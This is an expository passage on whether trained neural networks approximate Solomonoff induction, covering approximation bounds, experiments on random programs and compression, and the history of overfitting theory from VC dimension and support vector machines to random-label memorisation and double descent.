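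They write η for the gap, measured in bits over a whole sequence. A predictor's error is the squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones, added up over all symbols and all predictions. If tasks come up as often as they did in training, the gap adds at most η ln 2 to the average error. For a single task with prior weight *w*, the total error can be as high as about

1.1 × (log₂(1/*w*) + η/*w*).

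If the gap is 0.01 bits, the average error rises by less than 0.007. On a task with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the perfect mixture's total error is at most about 14. But the imperfect network's bound for that task contains the term 0.01/2⁻²⁰, which is about 10,000.

Li and Teng show how such a failure could arise. Suppose a task always prints the same sequence, and only one training sequence in 2²⁰ starts the way this one does. Suppose also that we damage the perfect mixture so that, after this opening, it gives even odds for each of the next 10,485 symbols. Each damaged prediction adds at most one bit of log loss, and at most one sequence in 2²⁰ reaches it, so the expected log loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. But on the rare task, the predictor makes 10,485 useless forecasts in a row. Each adds 1/2 to the error, for a total of over 5,000. Under a universal prior, there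 are infinitely many tasks on which a small gap can cause errors about this large.

The theorem shows that a network with a low average loss can still do badly on some tasks, but not that gradient descent produces such networks. A real network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so it may do well on a rare task that resembles common ones. Real gaps are also much larger than 0.01 bits. By the corrected scaling law, Chinchilla's avoidable loss is about 0.16 nats per token, or over 200 bits across 1,000 tokens. With a gap that large, the bound for a one-in-a-million task is far above the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing about how well the network does on that task.

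Developers can protect the tasks they care about by giving those tasks a larger share of the training data. If a family of related tasks makes up 1% of the data, a gap of 0.01 adds a term of 0.01/0.01 = 1 to the family's average error. Li and Teng give this as a reason to collect or generate examples of important but rare tasks.

Their results also show that the choice of universal computer can matter more for an imperfect predictor than for a perfect one. For a perfect predictor, switching to another computer adds at most the length of a translator, *c* bits, to the total log loss. For an imperfect one, weighting tasks by the second computer's prior can multiply the effect of the gap by as much as 4ᶜ, which is about a million for a ten-bit translator.

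### Training as a search for programs

Genewein and colleagues describe what a trained network does with its input. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar ideas to the training process in a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. He wanted to explain why learning to predict unlabelled data should help with another task that people care about.

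Call the unlabelled data X and the task data Y. A good compressor should need no more bits for X and Y together than for the two separately, because it can use patterns in X to shorten Y. Suppose X alone takes a million bits, Y alone takes 10,000, and the two together take 1,004,000. Y then adds only 4,000 bits instead of 10,000, and the 6,000 bits saved measure how much X and Y have in common.

The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that prints the data, and its user could be sure that no other method would have got much more help from X. This compressor is incomputable, but Sutskever sees gradient descent on a large network as a miniature version of it. The network is a computer with limited memory and a limited number of steps, the parameters are its program, and training searches for a program that compresses the data. Bigger networks should come closer to the ideal. He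 also thinks this explains why new architectures rarely help much, since the old one can usually simulate them. The transformer was an exception because the small memory of earlier recurrent networks had been a bottleneck.

Sutskever presented this as a useful way of thinking that still needed a lot of hand-waving. He said that one can explain the behaviour of GPT models without it, by saying that they learn which text tends to follow which. According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a questioner raised another difficulty, that the order of the data matters when training a network but not for Kolmogorov complexity. Sutskever has since said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

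*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) makes a fuller case that training finds programs, a hypothesis that it says many researchers at leading laboratories hold but seldom write down. Furman uses "program" to mean any solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, as opposed to a single piece that takes every input, which would be a lookup table. The clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add whole numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. Its training data contained only sums and their answers, but researchers who studied its parameters found that it had learned a method of turning each number into an angle, combining the angles, and choosing the answer whose angle matches.

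Furman argues indirectly, from model size, that the functions networks learn must have some special structure. To approximate every smooth function of *d* inputs to within an error ε, a model needs at least roughly ε^(−*d*/*r*) parameters, where *r* measures how smooth the functions are. With ε = 0.1 and *r* = 2, that is 100,000 parameters for 10 inputs and 10⁵⁰ for 100. A photograph has far more than 100 inputs, yet networks of practical size can recognise what is in it.

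Furman thinks this structure is composition from small parts. If a reasonably small circuit of logic gates can compute a function, so can a reasonably small network. Some functions that deep networks can compute with few parameters require exponentially many in shallow networks, and these functions tend to be built up step by step. Furman accepts that this falls short of proof, since some other structure could make real problems manageable.

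The hypothesis also lacks an exact definition of its main term. Programs are discrete, so changing one instruction can change everything a program does, but a network's parameters are continuous, and someone could shift them gradually from one method of adding to another with no point at which the program changes. The answers alone can't show which method a network uses, because a memorised table of sums can give the same answers as the method with angles.

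### A circuit of fixed size

Critics object that gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a circuit whose structure, size and running time people fixed in advance, rather than searching over programs. Solomonoff's programs differ in length and can run for any number of steps, so the critics think his prior doesn't apply to a fixed circuit.

The part of the objection about size has a good answer, at least for ordinary programs. Suppose a computer runs strings of exactly 100 bits and ignores whatever follows a complete program. A program that needs only 20 bits leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings run it, a share of 2⁻²⁰. A program that needs 50 bits has a share of 2⁻⁵⁰. Choosing a string at random therefore gives each program the weight Solomonoff would give it, even though all the strings have the same length.

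Something similar happens in networks. Furman notes that a network with neurons that never fire behaves like a smaller network. Consider a single unit that computes *a* × max(0, *wx* + *b*) for inputs *x* between 0 and 1. If *w* and *b* are random numbers between −1 and 1, there is a 37.5% chance that the unit never fires, whatever the value of *a*. The function "always 0" therefore fills 37.5% of the parameter space, while each other function the unit can compute fills a share of zero. In a large network, too, a simple function should leave many parameters free to vary and so fill more of the space. If training picked at random among the settings that fit the data, it would favour simple functions, even though the loss formula has no term for simplicity. *Singular learning theory* studies the directions in which parameters can change without affecting what the network does. Furman hopes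 it will connect networks to programs exactly, but the most explicit work on this concerns a toy learning machine.

Gradient descent, however, moves downhill from a starting point rather than picking at random, and some simple functions have no slope leading to them. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and each label shows whether 50 secret positions contain an odd number of 1s. A short program can compute the label, and linear algebra can find the positions from little more than 100 examples. But a guess that gets one position wrong matches only half the labels, which is no better than a guess that gets them all wrong. Gradient descent therefore has almost no slope to follow, a problem much like the one Minsky described in 1961.

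Nobody has proved that the share of parameter space a function fills predicts where gradient descent ends up. Furman suggests that programs with parts in common may lie close together, with simple ones on the downhill path to more complex ones, but calls this speculative. A preference for functions that small circuits can compute would also be closer to Schmidhuber's Speed Prior than to Solomonoff's prior, because a short program that runs for a very long time may need an enormous circuit.

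The objection's point about running time is correct for a single pass through a transformer, which always applies the same number of layers. But a language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call *chain of thought*. Everything it writes becomes part of its input, so the same circuit runs repeatedly with the text as its memory, just as an ordinary computer combines a fixed circuit with a memory. Ebtekar and colleagues say that reasoning modes and attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of the input, are rapidly moving leading models towards general and even universal computation. The limited length of the input still limits what a model can compute, as limited memory does for any real computer.

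*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2026) connects this kind of reasoning to Levin search, with chains of reasoning steps in place of programs. A model that has learned from past solutions assigns a higher probability to successful chains, which shortens the search for them. Solomonoff had planned to speed up his search in the same way, but with a compressor instead of a neural network.

Chain of thought shows that a trained model could run long programs, but not that training leads to the right ones. The derivation from log loss no longer fully applies, because it assumes that everything in the input is evidence about the task, and the model itself wrote the intermediate steps. Genewein and colleagues describe the same problem in models that take actions, and call the resulting mistakes *causal delusions*. In the problem with the tiger and the gold, suppose a network learns from records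 of players who knew which door was safe. When the network plays, it lacks that information, so it picks a door at random and then treats its own choice as evidence that the gold is there. To avoid this, a model needs training in which it acts and observes the consequences. Developers already train models on rewards and human feedback, but Genewein and colleagues regard doing this on a large scale, in a way that theory can justify, as an open problem.

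## Tests of whether trained networks behave like universal predictors

The argument from log loss describes the best possible network, and only experiments can show how close real ones come to it. Some researchers train small networks on data for which they can calculate the ideal forecasts, or at least put a limit on the ideal loss. Others test existing language models on data that look nothing like text.

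### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues first tested networks on data for which the optimal predictor is known. They generated binary sequences from random context trees up to 24 bits deep. For such data, context-tree weighting, the method used in Veness's agent, computes the exact Bayesian mixture. They trained transformers, LSTMs, simple recurrent networks, and recurrent networks with a stack or tape as extra memory. Each type came in three sizes, and the transformers ranged from two layers of width 16 to six layers of width 256. Every network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, each up to 256 symbols long.

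Larger networks had lower regret in every family. The forecasts of the largest transformer were almost indistinguishable from those of context-tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came close. This extends the earlier result on sequences with one symbol of memory to a mixture over a huge number of trees. The networks with an extra tape were among the worst even though the tape should have helped, probably because training never taught them to use it. The matching forecasts show that gradient descent can find a very good substitute for the context-tree weighting calculation, though the network may not do the same calculation inside.

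The main experiment used random programs in a language with seven instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract 1, loop, and print. The program `+[.+]`, for example, prints the numbers 1 to 16. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's forecasts even for this language, so the team used an upper limit on his predictor's loss. Each instruction has a probability of 1/7, equivalent to 2.8 bits, and the predictor's loss on an output can't exceed the total bits in a program that prints it. The five instructions in `+[.+]` total 14 bits, so the limit for the numbers 1 to 16 is 14 bits, compared with a loss of 65 bits for a predictor that gives all 17 possible symbols equal probability.

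Every network's average loss was below this limit, even though the limit was calculated from the programs themselves, which the networks never received. The networks could still be far from the ideal, because Solomonoff's predictor adds up every program that gives the same output, and its loss could be far below the limit. The networks' loss rose with the length of the program behind a sequence, as the theory predicts.

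The training data were also simpler than "all computer programs" suggests. Only about one random program in 5,000 printed anything other than a regular pattern, so roughly 13,000 of the 64 million training sequences would have been irregular. The team found a better way of choosing programs that raised the share to 2.5%, but they published before retraining the networks on the new sequences.

They then tested whether training on random programs helps networks with the context trees and with 15 tasks such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. Transformers transferred best to the tasks and LSTMs to the trees. But accuracy on the tasks was only slightly better than that of a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability, which a network could beat by learning that symbols tend to repeat. The result shows that random programs contain some patterns that are useful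 elsewhere, but not that the networks learned a universal method.

### Longer sequences

The networks failed most clearly when the team tested them on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The transformers' forecasts deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, and their regret was often ten times that of the other networks. LSTMs performed best. A true Bayesian mixture's forecasts would have improved with length, since every extra symbol is more evidence about the source.

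The likely cause is how transformers track order. A transformer processes its whole input at once, so its designers attach a label to each symbol to mark its position. These networks used fixed patterns of sine and cosine waves as labels, and the ones for positions above 256 never occurred in training. An LSTM needs no labels because it reads one symbol at a time. Anian Ruoss and several of the same colleagues had found in 2023 that randomising the labels during training helps transformers with longer sequences, which supports this explanation.

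The failure may therefore be due more to one design choice than to transformers in general. Still, these networks had learned a procedure tied to the positions they were trained on, whereas someone who understands smoothed counting can keep counting after the 256th symbol. The derivation from log loss gives no guarantee beyond the training length, and Li and Teng's *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* still lists longer sequences as an open problem.

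### Training without natural data

Cowsik and colleagues address the shortage of interesting programs by training a network to write them. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), they start with two untrained networks, a generator that writes programs and a learner that trains to predict the bytes those programs print. The generator earns a reward when training on a program's output would move the learner's parameters in roughly the direction they have recently been moving. This favours programs that are neither too easy nor too hard for the learner at its current level.

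The learner never trained on natural data, but its loss on several natural data sets fell predictably as the team used more computation, and it became capable of in-context learning. This is a harder test of transfer than the 15 tasks because nobody designed the natural data to resemble the output of small programs.

A falling loss curve doesn't show how low the loss will go. Program outputs can teach a network to notice repetition, nesting or counting, but they can't teach it that Paris is in France, so a network trained on them should still predict text less well than one trained on text. The experiment does support the idea that part of the skill of prediction doesn't depend on the subject.

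### A text model that compresses images and speech

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested existing models for such a skill. They used *arithmetic coding*, which turns any predictor into a compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, keeps the part for the symbol that came next, and repeats. At the end it sends a binary fraction inside the remaining interval. In their example, the string AIXI narrows the interval to between 0.322 and 0.341, and seven bits are enough to specify a number in it. Better predictions leave a wider interval, so the coder needs fewer bits.

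The team tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on text, on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small grey image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and turned each byte of image or sound into a text character by removing its last bit, which they added back to the compressed file. The model therefore received images and speech as strings of meaningless characters. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, without counting the model itself. The figures for the four standard programs are for uncut data.

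| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 (general) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
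| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

The largest Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. The paper's abstract gives better rates than its results table, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but the ranking is the same. The small transformer, which had learned little besides Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of everything that wasn't text. Chinchilla's compression improved as it went through each piece, so it was adapting to its input. Delétang and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that Chinchilla's training text included some encoded images or sound.

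If the model counts as part of the compressed file, Chinchilla does far worse than PNG on one gigabyte of images. At two bytes per parameter, its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so the total is about 14,000% of the images' original size. Chinchilla saves about 0.105 bytes more than PNG per byte of image, so it would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of images to offset its own size.

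The figures that include the model's size matter for storage, and they show that this is an impractical way to store photographs. The figures that exclude it are a fairer test of whether learning from text carries over to other data, because DeepMind fixed the parameters before the model processed any of these images, and the parameters presumably contain very little information about them. PNG and FLAC are undemanding baselines, though, since they are fast, hand-designed formats and not the best predictors anyone could build.

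Later work suggests that this kind of transfer is fragile. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained much smaller transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images and sound. These models could handle several kinds of data if trained on them, but generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not seen. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied Delétang's method to a wider range of recordings, and FLAC compressed better in nearly every case. On bird sounds at 8 bits per sample, FLAC reduced the data about sixfold and the text model about fourfold. The text model did better than FLAC on only two collections, both at 8 bits per sample, one of which contained short spoken words. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters hardly helped and often made compression worse.

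Delétang's speech result therefore seems to depend on the type of recording. A universal predictor would compress every recording at least as well as FLAC, once it had used a limited number of extra bits to learn the regularities that FLAC exploits, but these text models did not.

### A proof that applies to almost any predictor

Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei claim a more direct link in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They turn a trained model into a set of programs, each containing a text compressed with the model, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed for generating a continuation. They treat the model's parameters as built into the universal computer, so the parameters don't count towards the programs' length. Adding up the weights of these programs gives a probability for the text that is never higher than Solomonoff's. Training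 lowers the loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises this probability towards Solomonoff's.

The construction is sound, but it would work equally well for the two-parameter model of alternating symbols. Any predictor can be built into the computer to get a probability below Solomonoff's, and any improvement to the predictor will raise that probability. The proof doesn't show how much of the gap is left. According to Zenil and two co-authors, whose experiment comes next, Wan and Mei openly assume in a later version that the constructed probability is already close to Solomonoff's, which is the point in dispute.

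Wan and Mei also reason that a model should learn fastest from examples it currently predicts badly. To test this, they put ten worked examples in the prompt, using either those on which the model was least confident of the right answer or those on which it was most confident. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on spotting spam, naming emotions and sorting news stories. In all 12 comparisons, accuracy was higher with the low-confidence examples, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. The largest gap was on spam, where one small model scored 76.6% with the high-confidence examples and 90.1% with the low-confidence ones.

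This may be useful advice for writing prompts, but it hardly tests the theory, because almost any account of learning predicts that an example teaches more when the learner doesn't already know the answer. Randomly chosen examples would also have been a more informative baseline than the easiest ones.

### Digit streams from short programs

The strongest evidence against the idea that trained networks behave like universal predictors comes from Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They tested 26 language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They gave the models streams of digits from a fixed set of 177,591 programs and recorded the probability that each model gave to the next digit.

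Since Solomonoff's forecasts can't be computed, the test compares each model with a much simpler predictor. The *Krichevsky–Trofimov code* predicts from how often each symbol has occurred, ignoring order, and adds half an observation to each count instead of a whole one. With two possible symbols, it uses 2.5 bits to encode ten 0s in a row. It uses 12 bits for 0101010101, more than the 10 needed by always predicting 1/2 for each symbol. A good general predictor should easily beat it on patterned streams and never do much worse on the rest.

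Zenil and colleagues gave the code a prior weight of 0.10. Under the usual regret bound, a Bayesian mixture with that weight can trail the code by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, on any stream. After 24 symbols, every model had exceeded that limit. The best trailed the code by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

A mixture that gave the code a weight of up to 4.4% could still lose 4.5 bits. In Solomonoff's theory the weight depends on the universal computer and needn't be 10%. If the code takes 13 bits to describe on that computer, the mixture could fall 13 bits behind. Failing the 3.32-bit test is therefore weak evidence by itself. Longer streams are more informative. Over 256 symbols, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture with a smaller weight on the code would. Other models kept falling further behind, which a mixture that includes the code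 can't do indefinitely.

Part of the loss may have little to do with failing to find patterns. A language model always assigns some probability to commas, spaces and words. If it assigns them half, it loses one bit on every digit even if it predicts perfectly which digit comes next, and the median model lost only about 1.5 bits per symbol relative to the code. Zenil and colleagues found that the measure on which models looked most like Solomonoff's predictor mainly tracked how much probability they gave to symbols outside the stream's alphabet. They conclude that neither size nor post-training has been shown to bring models closer to weighting programs by length. But giving commas too much probability is still a failure to learn, because a good predictor would give them very little after a dozen digits without one.

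### Should a model trained on text pass?

Human text contains many digits, but mostly in short sequences such as dates, prices and phone numbers. After eight digits, it is therefore reasonable for a model trained on this text to predict something other than another digit. The same point follows from Young's theory of training, in which the ideal predictor for a model trained on documents is a prior already updated on those documents. Such a predictor could reasonably be at a disadvantage at the start of a long stream of digits.

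However, the handicap should not keep growing. Ebtekar and colleagues compare an ideal predictor with everything a designer could easily obtain, including a few lines of code that count symbols. Background knowledge of the web would not make their predictor fall ever further behind such code. A perfect learner trained on text could therefore fail at 24 symbols, but it would eventually have to stop falling further behind, as three of the 26 models visibly did.

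Real models are imperfect, and under Li and Teng's bounds a model that is close to the ideal on average can still make large errors on rare kinds of data. Digit streams from artificial programs are surely rare. The tested models were also far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and some stored their parameters at as little as 1.9 bits each. The tested models had to give a probability for the next digit directly, while a current system could write a program, check it against the stream and use it to predict the rest. Zenil and colleagues accept that systems such as Fable and Astra, which they describe as combining networks with explicit programs, are better candidates.

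Delétang's table partly tests whether model size matters. On random bytes, no predictor can do better on average than equal probabilities, so any expansion is regret. It came to about 1,440 bits per 2,048-byte piece for the Chinchilla model with 1 billion parameters, 260 for the one with 7 billion and 130 for the one with 70 billion. The larger models lost far fewer bits by predicting patterns that weren't there, though even the largest lost far more than 13. The data and the rival predictor differ from those in the digit test, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they make it hard to believe that size has no effect.

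Zenil and colleagues also argue that minimising log loss cannot by itself produce Solomonoff induction, because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the data, not on program length. Grau-Moya and colleagues could agree, since in their experiments the preference for short programs came from training data generated by random programs. The disagreement is over whether human text supplies a similar preference, and applying the digit test to networks trained on random programs would help to settle it. If those networks' predictions also kept getting worse, the problem would lie in the networks or their training rather than in the text.

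### General method or many patterns

Across these experiments, networks could come very close to the best predictor for the kind of data they trained on, but they became unreliable as the data changed in length, type of signal or origin. Larger networks usually did better, with the audio benchmark as the main exception. The image and self-play results show some transfer to unfamiliar data, but it is uneven in a way that a universal predictor's would not be.

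That leaves open whether a network has learned a general method that it applies imperfectly, or so many particular patterns that one of them often fits. Most of the tests can't distinguish the two, because average performance on a large collection of data would be good in both cases.

A sharper test would disguise a sequence with a familiar rule, such as the digits of the counting numbers (1234567891011...), which appear many times in any language model's training data. Each digit would be replaced according to a random permutation, so that every 1 might become a 7 and every 2 a 0. The program that generates the new sequence differs from the original only by a table of ten entries. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, such tables, so a learner that works with programs should lose only about 22 extra bits finding the right one, plus a small constant, however long the sequence runs. A learner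 that relies on having seen the sequence in training would keep losing bits as new numbers appeared.

The same comparison could be made with thousands of newly generated rules of different lengths, on streams longer than any in training. The rules should run quickly and contain no hidden keys, since no practical learner could find those. Higher loss at the start of an unfamiliar stream is reasonable for a model trained on text, so the test should check whether the model's loss relative to the true program levels off. It might level off for rules of up to, say, 40 bits and fail to for longer ones. The length at which it fails would measure how general the learned method is.

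## Why models with very many parameters do not simply memorise

Critics of tuned models have long suspected them of storing examples instead of learning a rule. They argue that a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit any data, so a good fit does not explain the data.

The best-known version of this objection comes from physics. In 1953, Freeman Dyson showed Enrico Fermi his group's calculations of how mesons scatter off protons, which agreed well with Fermi's measurements. Dyson (2004) recalls that Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculations used, and he answered four. Fermi replied that his friend John von Neumann used to say "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and that with a fifth he could make it wiggle its trunk. Dyson's group finished the calculations and moved on to other subjects. Fifty years later, Dyson thought Fermi had been right, because mesons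 and protons are made of quarks, which nobody had discovered in 1953.

Fermi had already given Dyson better reasons to doubt the theory, which had neither a clear physical picture nor consistent mathematics behind it. The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a formula can fit. The blogger telescoper (2021), in *How to fit any dataset with a single parameter*, quotes Laurent Boué's result that a smooth formula with one parameter can approximate any data set. The parameter's digits encode the data, so storing a million bits takes a parameter about a million binary digits long.

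### Bias, variance and capacity

Statisticians explain the danger of extra parameters as a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose a quantity equals *x*. A researcher measures it at *x* = −1, 0 and 1, with random errors of variance 0.25, fits a formula to the measurements, and predicts the value at *x* = 2. *Bias* is the distance between the true value and the average prediction over many repetitions of the experiment. *Variance* is how much the predictions scatter around their average.

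| Formula | Parameters | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 4.00 | 0.08 | 4.08 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

The constant predicts about 0 when the truth is 2. The parabola passes through all three measurements, and its prediction is the first measurement minus three times the second plus three times the third. This multiplies the variance of the measurement errors by 1 + 9 + 9 = 19. In the textbook account, error falls and then rises as a model gets more parameters, so the best model has an intermediate number of parameters.

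Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a measure of flexibility, the *VC dimension*, that doesn't count parameters. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) identifies their short 1968 paper as the first on the theory. The VC dimension of a type of rule is the largest number of points that rules of that type can label in every possible way, when the points are placed as conveniently as possible. For example, rules of the form "yes inside some interval, no outside it" can label two points on a line in all four ways, but they can't label three points yes, no, yes, so their VC dimension is 2.

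When a model's dimension is low, a good fit is stronger evidence of a real pattern. Intervals can label 100 points in 5,051 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible ways. If the labels were coin tosses, the chance that some interval would fit them all would be less than 1 in 10²⁶, so an interval that fits almost certainly reflects a real pattern. By contrast, the rule "yes where sin(*wx*) is positive" has one parameter but an infinite dimension, because a suitable *w* can produce any labels on any number of suitably chosen points.

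The theory turns this reasoning into a guarantee. With dimension *h* and *n* independent training examples, the following holds with 95% confidence for every rule of the type:

true error ≤ training error + √((*h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + ln 80) / *n*).

For a dimension of *h* = 10 and *n* = 10,000 examples, the margin is 9.5 percentage points. If the dimension exceeds the number of examples, there is no useful guarantee.

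The guarantee limits overfitting, but a small family of rules can still fit badly. Ebtekar and colleagues compare the 361 straight lines on the numbers 0 to 18 with the 130,321 cubics. Three randomly chosen values have 6,859 possible combinations. Some line fits only one in 19 of these, while some cubic fits every one. A line that fits is therefore better evidence than a cubic that fits, though the theory doesn't determine which small family to choose. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* proposed *structural risk minimisation*, which arranges families in order of capacity and chooses the one with the best balance between training error and the margin, but somebody still has to decide the order.

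### Support vector machines

Vapnik later joined Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun was building neural networks to read handwritten digits. The same group produced the networks' main rival, the support vector machine. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates its invention to 1991, when her colleague Bernhard Boser decided to implement one of Vapnik's algorithms.

A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. This distance is the *margin*. If all the examples lie within a distance *R* of the centre and the margin is γ, the capacity is at most about (*R*/γ)², however many features each example has. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.1, this limit is about 100.

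The *kernel trick* makes it practical to use so many features. Suppose each input has two numbers, such as (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the designer wants features for all the squares and products. The machine needs only a measure of similarity between two inputs, which it gets by multiplying matching features and adding the results. If it calculates every feature, with a factor of √2 on the mixed product, the similarity is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. Squaring 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 gives the same answer without calculating any of the features.

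Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, compared the two approaches on digits.

| Data | Support vector machine | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Postal digits, 7,300 for training | 4.2% errors | 5.1% (five layers, designed for images), 6.6% (best with two layers) |
| NIST digits, 60,000 for training | 1.1% errors | 1.7% (LeNet-1), 1.1% (LeNet-4) |

On the postal digits, they tried features made by multiplying up to seven pixels together. Going from two pixels to seven raised the number of features from about 33,000 to over ten trillion, but the error rate stayed between 4.2% and 4.7%. Vapnik's theory had therefore already answered von Neumann's objection that a model with enough parameters can fit an elephant, at least for this type of model. The machine was also a serious candidate for a general method derived from a principle, because it used no knowledge of images. It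 would have done equally well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way.

Support vector machines were also more dependable to train. An AT&T abstract in DIMACS's *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition* explains that a support vector machine minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints, while a network's loss is non-convex and can have many local minima. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, adds that support vector machines needed less expertise and gave repeatable results. By the late 1990s, most serious researchers in the field had given up on training networks by backpropagation.

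LeCun told Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, that neural networks became "the topic of mockery" although they worked very well, because people preferred methods whose theory was easier. He considers that preference a mistake in method. In a review of one of Vapnik's books, Shalizi wrote that the theorist seemed almost hurt that something as unanalytical as a neural network could sometimes outperform machines built on his principles.

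Hinton and LeCun both saw that support vector machines can't learn features in several stages because, like Rosenblatt's perceptron, they tune one layer of weights on top of features that training never changes. This was a serious weakness for photographs and speech, though it mattered little for small pictures of digits.

In *Interview with Vladimir Vapnik*, Vapnik describes a classification problem called "forest", on which accuracy rose from about 86% with 15,000 examples to 98% with 500,000. He concludes that a good decision rule "cannot be described by a very few parameters".

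### The bets of 1995

Jackel and Vapnik made two bets about neural networks in 1995. Hinton showed the document in a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, and described its terms:

- Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically, with conditions and bounds, why big networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, and added that he would win anyway if he was the one to work it out.
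- Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

Hinton judged that both men were wrong. Nobody had produced the theory by 2000, and LeCun and others were working on networks again by 2005. Hinton blames the networks' poor results in the 1990s on practical limits. Computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets were hundreds of times too small, and the initial weights were usually too small for the slopes to reach the early layers. Hinton had a reason to defend networks, having spent his career on them, but their later success with faster computers and more data supports his explanation.

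The theory that Jackel expected still didn't exist when neural networks became the dominant method in speech and image recognition. The statistician Breiman (1995) had listed as an open question why networks with so many parameters don't overfit. LeCun told Fridman in *Yann LeCun* that every textbook from before deep learning said a model must have fewer parameters than training examples, and that they were all wrong about this.

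### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) tested how much a successful network could memorise. They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks on them with the same settings as for the correct labels. The table gives results without *regularisation*, meaning extra measures against overfitting such as a penalty on large weights.

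| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Guessing among ten categories gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that carried over to new pictures. But they had memorised the training set, and training took only a little longer than with true labels.

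The result is consistent with Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem, but it shows that their guarantee can't explain why these networks generalise. The guarantee doesn't apply to a model with enough capacity to fit any labels on the training set. The usual precautions can't be the main explanation either, because they raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only to about 89%. The same network, trained in the same way, memorised the labels when they had no pattern and generalised when they did.

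### Double descent

In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits. Each digit has ten target outputs, so an exact fit has to match 40,000 numbers. As they widened the network, test error fell and then rose, as the textbook curve predicts, towards a peak at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. When they widened it further, the error fell again, which the textbook curve does not predict. They named the whole curve *double descent*.

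A small example shows why the peak comes where the model can only just fit the data. Suppose the true answer is always 0, but the only training example has a feature of 0.1 and a mistaken label of 0.3. A model that multiplies the feature by a single parameter must set that parameter to 3 to fit the example, so it predicts 3 for a new input with a feature of 1.

Adding another feature, equal to 1 in both inputs, gives the model a second parameter, and infinitely many pairs of parameters now fit the example exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Its values are about 0.03 and 0.30, so the prediction for the new input is 0.33. The larger model still fits the mistaken label exactly, but the label distorts the new prediction much less because the extra parameter allows a solution with smaller values.

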